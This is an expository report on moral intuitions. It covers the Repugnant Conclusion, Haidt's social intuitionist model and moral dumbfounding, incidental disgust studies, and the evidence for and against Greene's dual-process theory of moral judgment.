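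A drowning child is more upsetting than a claim about distance, so if strong emotion alone discredited a judgment, we would have to reject the verdict on the pond before the claim about distance. Few people would accept that. The verdict does not seem to depend on the emotion, because a person who felt very little could still see that a child's life matters more than clean shoes.

Derek Parfit introduced the third case in 1984. One world contains ten billion people who all have excellent lives. A second world contains people whose lives are barely worth living, but there are so many of them that their total welfare is greater. Parfit called the claim that the second world is better the *Repugnant Conclusion*, and most people find it hard to believe.

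One argument for it uses transitivity. Suppose welfare could be measured in numbers, and that in world A ten billion people each have a welfare of 100.

1. In world B, those ten billion people each have 101, and there are ten billion more people whose lives are worth living but have a welfare of only 1. B seems better than A, since everyone in A is better off and the extra people have lives worth living.
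2. In world C, the same twenty billion people each have 52. C seems better than B, because it is more equal and its total is 1,040 billion, compared with 1,020 billion in B.
3. By transitivity, C is better than A.

C has twice as many people as A, but each person has only about half the welfare. Repeating these steps with small enough increases in welfare leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

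So people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion must reject transitivity or one of the earlier steps. Huemer's preference for formal intuitions favours keeping transitivity, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the judgments in steps 1 and 2 are not formal. A person using reflective equilibrium could decide that she is more certain that the conclusion is false than that adding the extra people makes the world better. Sidgwick's conditions give her reasons for caution on both sides, because "barely worth living" is vague and careful people disagree about the conclusion.

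We also have a reason unrelated to emotion to distrust her verdict. Rawls wanted a judge to imagine every interest at stake, but nobody can imagine trillions of lives. She may be comparing one excellent life with one poor one and ignoring the numbers. However, the same problem would also weaken an intuition in favour of the larger population.

### Objections to the tests

Deciding what distorts moral judgment seems to require other moral judgments. If someone dismisses a judgment about donating because distance influenced it, she has already assumed that distance doesn't matter morally. Lenman raises this objection against Singer, who suggests that the preference for one death over five may be a "rational intuition", unlike the refusal to push the man in Footbridge. Lenman thinks Singer relies on moral intuitions just as his opponents do, and merely gives his own a better name.

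This shows that the tests are not morally neutral, but they may still be useful. Scientists check one instrument against another without first proving that any of them is reliable. Some distortions are also uncontroversial. Lenman mentions an experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at the word "often". Someone who learned that this was why she disapproved of a man who often gives to charity would presumably change her mind, whatever moral theory she held. The tests are much less useful when people disagree about whether something is a distortion, as they do about distance.

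Reflection may also strengthen a bias. Kauppinen points out that the result of reflective equilibrium depends on the judgments a person starts with. A brainwashed person may have perfectly coherent beliefs, and wide reflective equilibrium may not help, since he will probably regard the brainwashing as a good education.

Sidgwick's own book contains an example. When he described the duties of kindness that he thought everyone would accept, he suggested that people perhaps owe more to members of their own race than to others. He was reporting common opinion, and his principle that everyone's good matters equally counts against this view. But if he had asked only educated Englishmen of his time, he might have found very little disagreement with it.

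Kauppinen's preferred reply comes from the philosopher Mark van Roojen, who would give weight only to propositions that seem true to the person and fit with others that seem true. This would exclude slogans that someone repeats without finding them intuitive. It would do less to correct for an upbringing that made false claims seem true. Someone with such an upbringing needs to hear from people who were raised differently, especially those whom his beliefs disadvantage. Rawls's requirement that everyone concerned should have a chance to speak may therefore bring out errors that solitary reflection would miss, as well as being fair. Experiments are needed to test whether reflection actually makes people's judgments more stable.

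Finally, very few intuitions may pass the tests, or different ones may pass for different people. Sidgwick kept a few abstract principles and became a utilitarian, while Ross kept seven duties and rejected utilitarianism. Both were careful, yet each denied something the other accepted. If a principle fails whenever a competent person disagrees with it, neither man's list passes. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on an intuition that other people lack to reading one thermometer picked at random from a box of a hundred, some of which are faulty.

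Bedke thinks the comparison overstates the problem, because people don't always lose their justification for believing what they see when someone else reports seeing something different. People who disagree about a verdict may also agree about what matters. Two people who disagree about Footbridge may both think that the man's death counts against pushing him and that the five lives count in favour, but give these considerations different weight. Ross called only the considerations themselves self-evident, so this disagreement doesn't affect his view.

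That does not help when people disagree about the considerations, as Sidgwick and Ross did about whether promises matter apart from their results. Sometimes a person who lacks the intuition has misunderstood the question, but someone who says this of everyone who disagrees with her makes Sidgwick's last condition useless. She could instead accept that her intuition gives her some justification but not the certainty that Sidgwick wanted. His conditions were for the highest certainty attainable, and a belief can be reasonable without it.

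## Quick moral reactions in the social intuitionist model

Sidgwick did not want impulses and vague feelings to be mistaken for intuitions. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed that most everyday moral judgments come from reactions roughly like these. He called his account the *social intuitionist model*. He was arguing against the view, which he associated with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, that people reach moral judgments by conscious reasoning and that emotions are at most one input.

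Haidt uses "moral intuition" for what this report calls a gut reaction. In 2001 he defined it as a sudden moral *judgment*, but Haidt and Björklund (2008), in *Social intuitionists answer six questions about moral psychology*, defined it as a *feeling*. The change is useful because in the model intuitions cause judgments, and this is hard to test if an intuition is already a judgment.

Haidt presents his view as the psychological counterpart of intuitionism in philosophy, which holds that people can see some moral truths without argument. Haidt claims instead that gut reactions come first and produce the moral judgment. This could be true even if there were no moral truths.

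### The six links

The model has six processes, which Haidt calls links. Suppose Ana hears that a neighbour has moved his elderly mother into a care home.

1. *Intuitive judgment.* Ana disapproves as soon as she hears the news.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* She looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made, such as that the mother was happy at home.
3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She gives these arguments to her friend Ben, and they may change his judgment. Haidt's hypothesis is that they do so by triggering a new gut reaction in Ben, and not by being logically compelling.
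4. *Social persuasion.* Ben likes Ana, and the mere fact that she disapproves makes him more inclined to disapprove.
5. *Reasoned judgment.* Ana works out that the neighbour did nothing wrong and overrides her first reaction, though she may go on feeling it.
6. *Private reflection.* Ana imagines being the neighbour, awake every night with a mother who no longer recognises him, and feels sympathy. She now has two conflicting reactions. She may go with the stronger one or use a principle to choose between them.

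Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgments. He expects that people rarely override a gut reaction by reasoning alone, and that they do so mainly when the reaction is weak and they have attention to spare. He suggests this ability may be common only among philosophers. In conversation, the links form a cycle, since Ben can reply with arguments that trigger new reactions in Ana. If they both start with strong and opposite reactions, as people often do about abortion, arguing may only push them further apart.

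### What the model says about reasoning

Haidt explicitly says that reasoning influences moral judgment, although the title of his article compares moral reasoning to a tail wagged by a dog and people often take his model to deny it any influence. Four of the model's six links involve reasoning, and he holds that reasoned persuasion, reasoned judgment and private reflection all affect what people judge. He calls the model antirationalist only in the sense that moral reasoning is rarely the *direct* cause of a moral judgment. He and Björklund later titled a reply to critics *Social intuitionists reason, in conversation*.

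The model also describes how people judge rather than how they should judge. Haidt cites evidence that following moral intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy. He advises people who want to judge better to discuss a case with wise and open-minded people, because the discussion may trigger reactions they would not have had alone.

An argument can trigger feelings and give reasons at the same time, though a rationalist might object that persuading people by the first isn't persuading them by the second. Haidt's example is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which used images and metaphors to get white Americans to see and feel that segregation was unjust. The speech may have worked through feeling, but it did so partly by making people attend to what segregation did to its victims, which is a reason to oppose it.

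Haidt bases his doubts about private reasoning largely on research outside morality. In one experiment he describes, participants took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill they were told would produce the same symptoms as a shock. Those who had taken the pill tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The rest gave other explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Haidt thinks people explain their moral judgments in much the same way, by finding a plausible reason and mistaking it for the cause. He presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

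### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known example is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling together in France. One night they decide to have sex. Julie is on the pill and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping it secret makes them feel closer. Haidt reports that most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

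Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named this state in *Moral dumbfounding* and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". Their study appeared as a departmental report at Lund University and never went through peer review. It sampled only 30 or 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia (later counts differ).

University lecture slides that are also called *Moral Dumbfounding* quote the procedure. Each participant faced five tasks. Two were stories designed to be offensive but harmless, the one about Julie and Mark and one about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a corpse donated for research. In two others, which did not involve a moral judgment, the experimenter asked participants to drink juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sell their soul for two dollars by signing a paper that said it was not binding. The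 fifth task was Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. It served as a comparison because the researchers expected it to prompt ordinary reasoning.

After each answer, the experimenter argued against it. Participants then rated their confusion, irritation and confidence, and how much they had relied on reasoning or gut feeling. The researchers also counted "unsupported declarations", such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and admissions that participants could not explain themselves. Both were least common for Heinz and significantly more common for Julie and Mark.

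The share of participants who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% to 32% by the end, an increase of about four people. Most people therefore kept their judgment, but some seem to have changed their minds when they heard an argument, even in the study that made dumbfounding famous.

### Whether participants really lacked reasons

The study assumes that participants accepted the story's claim that nobody was harmed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) tested this in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* by asking 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that sex would not damage their relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

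In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the sex. The interviewer gave these 21 a list of possible reasons, then argued that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for their reasons again. Nobody who heard this argument changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they endorsed fell from about 2 to 0.3. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. These 15 looked dumbfounded, but all 21 still believed the sex would have bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

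In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. To qualify, a student had to believe that the siblings came to no harm and accept that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen qualified, and only four of them had said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept both his verdict and the principle that conflicted with it, so the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

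This figure probably underestimates dumbfounding as Haidt meant it, because it counts everyone who had a reason available as not dumbfounded. A student might have condemned the siblings first and inferred from this that they would suffer. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but reply that the belief in harm was sincere and gave students a reason to disapprove, wherever it came from. Their reply answers the claim that people had no reasons, but it does not show that those reasons produced their judgments, which is what Haidt disputes.

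The result for the 14 students without such reasons is more informative. Ten of them did not condemn the siblings, and we would expect more of them to do so if revulsion determined people's verdicts regardless of their beliefs. But the group is small, and these students may have differed from the others in ways the study did not measure.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a reason. Björklund and colleagues treated "It's just wrong" as an unsupported declaration. Royzman and colleagues found that students who wrote such statements were more likely to say, when asked weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if it harms nobody. On this reading, a student who writes "Incest is wrong" is briefly stating the rule they applied. Kronqvist and Elgabsi blame the story. They think it puts people in such an unfamiliar position regarding family and sexuality that it leaves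 them "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded".

### Later studies of dumbfounding

McHugh's (2018) doctoral thesis, *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"*, reports three studies that reliably produced dumbfounding in the laboratory. Two more addressed the objection that participants had reasons all along. People did not reliably state the principles that might have guided them, or apply them consistently across contexts. The reasons people endorse are therefore weaker evidence of the reasons they acted on, because someone who picks "harm" from a list may recognise it as a good reason only when she sees it. But people often apply principles inconsistently in ordinary reasoning too, so the inconsistency does not show that the principles had no influence.

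The lecture notes that accompany the slides raise a different objection to Royzman and colleagues. The original prediction was that harmless but offensive stories would produce more dumbfounding than a dilemma like Heinz's, and their study never made this comparison. McHugh and his co-authors made it in 2017. In their interviews, the stories about incest and cannibalism produced clearly more dumbfounding than Heinz and a trolley case, but the difference was weaker in computer-based versions. In 2023, McHugh and another group found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. The cannibalism story produced the most dumbfounding in China, but Footbridge produced the most in the other two samples, where participants refused to push the man and could not answer the argument for saving five. Dumbfounding therefore doesn't seem to depend on a story being both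 disgusting and harmless.

Dumbfounding may also depend on the question. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were much less likely to be dumbfounded when they had to justify a judgment about the person's character instead of the act. Some people who cannot explain why an act was wrong may still be able to say what it revealed about the person who did it.

If gut reactions come first and reasoning only defends them, distracting people should make their explanations worse without changing their judgments. Haidt predicted this in 2001, and Haidt and Björklund later briefly reported that a distracting task had increased dumbfounding but left judgments unchanged. McHugh ran four studies that distracted people and three that tried to make reasons easier to find, and concluded that the results gave only weak support to existing explanations of dumbfounding, including the idea that it comes from a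 conflict between fast and slow processes.

### Disgust from an unrelated source

Dumbfounding suggests that people often find reasons for a moral judgment after making it, but it does not show that feelings cause the judgment. A more direct test is to change what someone feels without changing the act she is judging. For example, a bad smell in the room can cause *incidental disgust*, which is disgust unrelated to the act.

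Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised highly hypnotisable people to feel disgust at a word, "often" for some and "take" for the others. The participants then judged six mildly or moderately disgusting stories, each containing one of the two words, and condemned the behaviour more strongly when the story contained the word that disgusted them. Haidt concluded that strengthening a gut feeling strengthens the moral judgment. Since the stories were already somewhat disgusting, this is evidence that disgust can make a judgment harsher, but weaker evidence that it can produce one on its own.

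Other researchers reported similar effects, but the overall evidence is poor. *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015), a meta-analysis of these experiments, found a small average effect that disappeared after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones. The claim that a passing, irrelevant feeling of disgust makes people judge more harshly is therefore not a secure basis for a theory of moral judgment.

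This weakens the social intuitionist model less than it might seem to, because the reactions in the model need not be disgust and are usually reactions to the act itself. But even disgust at the act did not explain much in the third study by Royzman and colleagues. Students who felt more disgusted by Julie and Mark were more likely to disapprove, but disgust no longer predicted disapproval once the researchers accounted for whether a student believed the siblings' relationship would suffer.

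### Late reasons and insensitivity to reasons

The evidence supports Haidt's claim that many moral judgments precede the reasons people offer for them. Such judgments can still be sensitive to reasons, in the sense that they would change if the relevant facts did. Suppose Julie and Mark turned out to be unrelated friends who had jokingly called each other brother and sister. Most people would presumably stop condemning them, which would show that their quick judgment had depended on kinship even if nobody had reasoned from it.

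Haidt lists a failure to respond to large changes in the facts as one sign that someone's reasoning is merely post hoc. But the dumbfounding interview does not change the facts. The interviewer repeats the story's claims about harm, which many participants don't believe. Hauser and colleagues did vary the facts, by making a death either a means or a side effect, a difference that many philosophers consider morally important. People's judgments changed, even though most of them could not state the principle.

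A gut reaction may also be the product of earlier reasoning. Someone might laugh at jokes about disabled people until a friend explains why they are cruel, and later wince at such jokes before she has thought about them. In the model, other people's reasons can give a person new intuitions. Haidt suggests that the schools Kohlberg set up in the 1970s, where students made and enforced their own rules, could have gradually trained the students' intuitions about fairness. If asked why a punishment was unfair, one of those students might have to search for an answer, and the answer she found might be an argument that had helped form her reaction years before.

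## Dual-process theory and the evidence on fast and slow judgments

Haidt thinks people seldom reach a moral judgment by private reasoning. Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory* of moral judgment gives reasoning a larger role. Greene agrees that quick emotional reactions produce many moral judgments, but thinks deliberate reasoning regularly produces others, and that the two processes tend to favour different answers.

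The theory applies a general distinction from psychology. Type 1 processing is fast, effortless and automatic, like reading a familiar word. Type 2 processing is slow, effortful and deliberate, like long division. In its original form, the theory makes two claims:

- Deontological judgments come mainly from Type 1 processing.
- Consequentialist judgments come mainly from Type 2 processing.

Deontological judgments could come from Type 1 processing even if consequentialist judgments don't come from Type 2 processing. People might feel immediately that they mustn't push the man in Footbridge, and also see immediately that five deaths are worse than one. Both kinds of judgment would then come from Type 1 processing. Greene also holds that emotion drives deontological judgments, which is a further claim because a process can be fast without being emotional.

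On Greene's account, Footbridge triggers a strong Type 1 response against pushing, which few people override. Switch triggers a weak response or none, so more people decide by counting lives. If he is right, people should give fewer consequentialist answers when something hinders Type 2 processing, and more when something encourages it. Researchers hinder it by setting a deadline, tiring people beforehand, or imposing *cognitive load*, a second task that occupies memory or attention. They encourage it by making people wait or telling them to think carefully.

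### The early experiments

Greene and four colleagues introduced the theory in 2001 with a brain-imaging study. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a scanner and judged whether the actions in 60 dilemmas were appropriate. In the *personal* dilemmas, such as Footbridge, the agent would seriously injure a particular person, and not merely by redirecting an existing threat. Others were impersonal, like Switch, and the rest had no moral content. Areas that earlier research had linked to emotion were more active during personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, and areas linked to working memory were less active. People also took longer to approve of the action in a personal dilemma than to disapprove, as they would if they first had to overcome a feeling against it.

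These results give the theory only weak support. The scans compared two kinds of dilemma rather than two answers to the same dilemma. The difference in speed was also misleading. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and traced the difference to a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the act. Those rejections lowered the average time for disapproving, but they were not evidence of how long people take to accept a sacrifice that would save more lives.

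In 2008, Greene and other colleagues tested the theory with cognitive load. They gave 82 students personal dilemmas on which people tend to disagree, and compared answers given with and without a second task, which was to press a button whenever a 5 appeared in a stream of digits. The second task slowed consequentialist answers by about three quarters of a second but did not slow deontological ones. This suggests that consequentialist answers needed some resource that the digit task also required. However, the students gave about as many consequentialist answers under load as without it. Florian Cova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 85 people, as part of a project to replicate well-known studies in experimental philosophy, and did not find the slowing.

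Later experiments have had conflicting results. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve reports in which hindering or encouraging deliberation had the predicted effect on people's answers and ten, including the 2008 study, in which it did not. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), one of the largest studies, tested over 1,400 participants in Sweden, Austria and the United States and found that neither time pressure nor cognitive load changed their moral judgments. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo found the reverse of Greene's prediction, with more consequentialist answers under extreme time pressure. Vega and colleagues linked fast answers to deontological judgments in one experiment and to consequentialist judgments in the next, which they had designed partly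 to replicate the first.

### What people answer first

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) examined whether individuals change their minds when given time to think, which comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one cannot show. They used a *two-response method*, in which each person answers the same dilemma twice. Participants first answered under a short deadline while remembering a pattern of dots. They then reconsidered the dilemma and gave a final answer, with no deadline or dots to remember. If consequentialist judgments require Type 2 processing, most people whose final answer was consequentialist should have first given a deontological one.

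People who reach a consequentialist judgment sometimes do so by deliberating and correcting their first answer, but most start with a consequentialist answer. Across four studies, when the final answer was consequentialist, the first answer was too in more than 70% of cases.

The method may hide some corrections, because people dislike contradicting an answer they have just given. But this reluctance would not explain why so many consequentialist answers appeared under pressure. Greene's defenders could also say that the deadline left time for a little Type 2 processing. No deadline can rule this out, since participants need time to read the question. But if a few seconds of divided attention are enough for Type 2 processing, it is not very slow or effortful.

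People who give the deontological answer also seem to notice the case against it. In *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017), participants answered two dilemmas in the usual form and two in which the numbers were reversed, so that acting would kill five people to save one. There is no reason to act in the reversed version. If someone who refuses the usual sacrifice has never considered the numbers, reversing them should not affect her confidence. In earlier work, however, refusers were slower and less confident in the usual version than in the reversed one, as if they felt some conflict.

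Someone who believes consequentialist reasoning is slow could reply that Type 2 processing starts at the same time as Type 1 and produces this doubt even when it does not determine the answer. Białek and De Neys tested this by having participants memorise a complicated pattern of dots while they answered. This extra mental load should have reduced the doubt if Type 2 processing produced it, but it had no effect across three studies. They concluded that people have two quick responses to such a dilemma, one deontological and one consequentialist, which may then compete.

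Most of their dilemmas were like Switch, with levers and redirected missiles. Greene expects a weak emotional response to such cases, so we learn less from the experiments about Footbridge. The experiments are still evidence against the idea that people must deliberate to take account of outcomes.

### Intuitive judgments that are not deontological

Another drawback of Footbridge as a test is that the deontological answer is also the one most people find immediately compelling, so an experimenter can't tell which of these features explains a result. *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (Kahane et al., 2012) separated the two features, and called a judgment "intuitive" if most people find it immediately compelling, whatever its content.

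Suppose a friend has spent weeks knitting you a scarf, and you think it is ugly. Most people find it obvious that you may say you like it, and they would justify the lie by its outcome. In this case the consequentialist judgment is intuitive, while the deontological judgment that you must not lie is counterintuitive.

Kahane and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas of both sorts. Participants found counterintuitive judgments more difficult, whether deontological or consequentialist. These judgments also went with more activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, which may be a sign of emotional conflict. Differences in brain activity depended largely on whether a judgment was intuitive, and much less on whether it was deontological. The effort that Greene attributed to consequentialist thinking may therefore come from going against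 a strong first impression, which in Footbridge is deontological.

"Intuitive" in this sense describes how most people respond to a case, not how a particular person reached her answer. For example, someone who immediately sees that pushing the man would save more lives, and feels no reluctance, makes a counterintuitive judgment without effort.

### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, researchers count every "no" as deontological and every "yes" as consequentialist. If fewer people say "yes", the researchers cannot tell whether participants care less about outcomes or more about not doing harm.

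In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used *process dissociation* to deal with this. They added dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevented, so both outcomes and duty count against it. If someone refuses to do harm in 90% of these added dilemmas and 50% of the ordinary ones, the difference, 0.4, estimates how often outcomes decide her answer. This is called *U*. In the ordinary dilemmas, all her refusals fall within the 60% of answers that outcomes do not decide, so her aversion to harm, *D*, is 50/60, or about 0.83. Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered *U*, as Greene would predict.

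However, refusing to harm someone in these dilemmas also means doing nothing, so a person who prefers not to get involved will seem to have strong deontological convictions. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues therefore proposed the *CNI model*, which measures sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

Each dilemma comes in four versions. A moral norm either forbids the act, as "Do not kill" does, or calls for it, as "Help those in need" does, and acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good. In the model, consequences settle a person's answer with probability *C*. If they don't, the norm settles it with probability *N*. If neither does, she chooses inaction with probability *I* and action otherwise. The probability that she chooses action for neither reason is therefore *r* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).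 The table gives the probability that she accepts the act in each version, with an invented example in which *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6.

| Norm | Benefits compared with costs | Probability of accepting the act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Greater | *C* + *r* | 0.36 |
| Forbids the act | Smaller | *r* | 0.16 |
| Calls for the act | Greater | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *r* | 0.76 |
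| Calls for the act | Smaller | (1 − *C*)*N* + *r* | 0.56 |

Researchers observe the rates in the last column and calculate *C*, *N* and *I* from them. Here, acceptance rises by 0.20 when the benefits exceed the costs, whichever norm applies, so *C* is 0.20. Acceptance rises by 0.40 when the norm calls for the act instead of forbidding it, and dividing 0.40 by 1 − *C* gives an *N* of 0.5. Since *r* is 0.16, *I* is 0.6.

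When Gawronski and colleagues used this model to test the effect of cognitive load, they found that load increased only people's preference for inaction and did not make them less sensitive to consequences. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* conclude that the 2013 result no longer supports the theory, because people under load may have just been more reluctant to act. The notes also point out that the new result fits badly with Bago and De Neys's. If load makes people prefer inaction, the hurried participants in Bago and De Neys's study should have given fewer consequentialist answers, since those answers required action.

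Experiments using the CNI model also bear on deontological judgments. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each person judged 48 dilemmas. Some were told to think about reasons for their answers, and others to rely on their spontaneous reactions. In all three experiments, those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms. They were more sensitive to consequences in only one experiment, and their preference for inaction did not change consistently.

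In the third experiment, another group had to think about their intuitive reactions. This did not increase their sensitivity to norms, so the effect seems to come specifically from thinking about reasons. Differences in how long people took did not explain it. The researchers did not control which reasons people considered, and some participants may have looked for a rule because a rule is the easiest reason to state. Even so, the effect is difficult to reconcile with the claim that deontological judgments come mainly from Type 1 processing. If they did, asking for reasons should have weakened the influence of norms or left it unchanged.

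### The two meta-analyses

Because so many experiments conflict, the average effect matters more than any one result. Rehren's 2024 meta-analysis covered deadlines, cognitive load, mental fatigue, and instructions or exercises meant to change how people think. *Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) then combined a much larger set of results.

| | Rehren | Fahrenwaldt and colleagues |
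|---|---|---|
| Material | 68 studies in 44 articles, 14,003 people | 139 studies in 80 reports |
| Effects combined | 109 | 731 |
| Average effect | *g* = 0.06 | odds ratio = 1.18 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.12 | 1.10 to 1.26 |
| Statistically significant? | No (*p* = 0.057) | Yes (*p* < 0.0001) |

The two averages are on different scales. Rehren's *g* is the difference, in standard deviations, between the group encouraged to deliberate and the other group, and a value of 0.06 is very small.

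An odds ratio compares odds, which are the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its alternative. Suppose half of the people who deliberate give the deontological answer, so their odds are 1. With an odds ratio of 1.18 in favour of intuitive deontology, the odds among people relying on intuition would be 1.18, and about 54% of them (1.18/2.18) would give the deontological answer. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 52% and 56%.

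Only one of the two results is statistically significant, but they disagree less than this suggests. By a standard conversion, Rehren's average corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.11, with an interval from 1.00 to roughly 1.24, which overlaps with most of the other interval. Both averages are in the direction Greene predicts, but they are far too small to support the idea that people usually reach deontological judgments quickly and consequentialist ones slowly. In a post about *Intuitive deontology?*, its co-author Rahal summarised the answer as "It's complicated" (rmrahal, 2025).

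Even Rehren's small average may be too high. The published results included few small studies that contradicted the theory, probably because researchers or journals held some back. One statistical correction for this reduced *g* to −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another reduced it to −0.11, which would mean that deliberation made people less consequentialist, but that method tends to overcorrect.

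Greene's defenders might object that many of the experiments were poor tests. Greene had recommended personal dilemmas on which people disagree, but studies that used only these had an average *g* of 0.05. The deadlines and distractions also may not have worked. Where researchers had checked that they did, *g* was 0.11 and significant, but not significantly larger than in the other studies. Combining several methods should have made deliberation easier to influence, yet studies that did so had a small average effect in the opposite direction.

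The strongest remaining objection is that many of the studies were small and few were preregistered, problems that a meta-analysis can't fix. But if these problems make the studies too weak to count against the theory, the studies can't be used to support it either.

### Greene's revision

In 2023, Greene replied to an article in which De Neys argued that people can produce both kinds of answer intuitively. Greene accepted that consequentialist judgments are not reliably slower and that both responses come to mind quickly. He still argues that the two responses come from distinct systems, one "more emotional" and the other "more rational".

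He relies mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion. These patients were much more willing than healthy people, or people with damage elsewhere, to accept harmful acts that would save more lives. Skin conductance tests showed that their emotional responses were impaired. Other researchers found the opposite in patients with damage to the hippocampus, who gave more deontological answers than usual, though another study disputes this. More recently, van Honk and colleagues reported more deontological answers after damage to part of the amygdala.

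If damage to one brain area makes a kind of answer more common and damage to another makes it less common, that answer and the alternative probably do not depend on exactly the same processes. This is better evidence for two systems than the difference between 50% and 54%. But the patient groups were small, and brain damage affects many abilities at once. The results also do not show that a consequentialist judgment involves reasoning, since someone who doesn't mind the idea of pushing a man may accept it without reasoning.

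Patil and colleagues address that last problem with different evidence. In eight studies with 4,204 participants, they compared people's answers to dilemmas with measures of how well and how willingly they reason about other things. Better or more willing reasoners tended to give more consequentialist answers. Several of the studies used process dissociation to measure sensitivity to outcomes separately from aversion to harm. Reasoning was associated with sensitivity to outcomes but not with aversion to harm, so the better reasoners were not simply less troubled by hurting people.

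This supports a connection between reasoning and consequentialist judgment, but it does not show that people reason at the moment they judge. A person who often compares harms and benefits may come to do it automatically, as a practised chess player sees a good move at a glance. That would explain both the correlation Patil and colleagues found and the consequentialist first answers Bago and De Neys found. The correlation also depends on what researchers measure. In three studies with 675 people, Bostyn and colleagues found no association between intelligence and consequentialist judgment (*r* = −0.02). If thinking does affect these judgments, people's inclination to think may matter more than their ability.

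Greene gives another reason for calling the deontological response more intuitive. People's objection to harming the man depends partly on whether the agent pushes him or uses a switch, and they are not aware of this influence. But someone who prefers one death to five knows that the number of deaths is the reason. This claim is about awareness and responsiveness to reasons, so it could be true even if both responses took the same time. Greene later came to favour accounts on which the two systems learn values in different ways.

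### What is left of the original theory

The evidence counts most against the theory's claim about consequentialist judgments. People usually do not need to correct a deontological reaction before they accept a sacrifice, at least when the choice is between one life and five. Harder comparisons may still require deliberation. If a policy would delay treatment for some patients to prevent a small risk to many others, it isn't immediately clear which outcome is better. Trolley cases make the arithmetic so easy that they are a poor guide to how people think about such policies.

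The claim about deontological judgments still holds in a weaker form. Some people refuse to push the man because of a quick reaction, and hurrying people may make such refusals slightly more common. But Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that thinking about reasons can also make people more responsive to norms, so a deontological judgment is not necessarily a gut reaction. Ross, for example, reflected for years on the duties of promising and gratitude. His case doesn't refute a theory about averages, but it illustrates why we can't infer from such a theory how a particular person arrived at her view.

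Greene's broader idea, that more than one process contributes to moral judgment, has stronger support. A person can recoil from harming someone and also see that more people will die if she doesn't harm him, and these two responses seem to vary independently. Which response prevails depends on the case and the person, and only slightly on how long she has to decide.

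## Speed, emotion and inference as separate features

If the time people take tells us little about which answer they will give, it may also tell us little about whether they have a rational intuition. However, a short argument suggests that rational intuitions are gut reactions, however long they take:

1. Rational intuitions are non-inferential.
2. Non-inferential judgments come from Type 1 processing.
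3. Whatever comes from Type 1 processing is a gut reaction.
4. Therefore, rational intuitions are gut reactions.

Psychologists seldom set out the argument like this. But Kauppinen points out in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* that many of them use "intuition" for anything that Type 1 processing produces. That usage makes the conclusion easy to reach.

### Testing the argument

Intuitionists agree that rational intuitions are non-inferential. But this shows that they come from Type 1 processing only if the person did no reasoning beforehand. The woman who wondered whether a promise is a reason to act did a good deal of reasoning before the principle seemed true to her.

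Someone might reply that only her preparation was slow, and that the last step was automatic because she could not decide when the principle would start to seem true. Kauppinen agrees that the response itself comes from Type 1 processing, even when it follows a conscious effort to understand the case.

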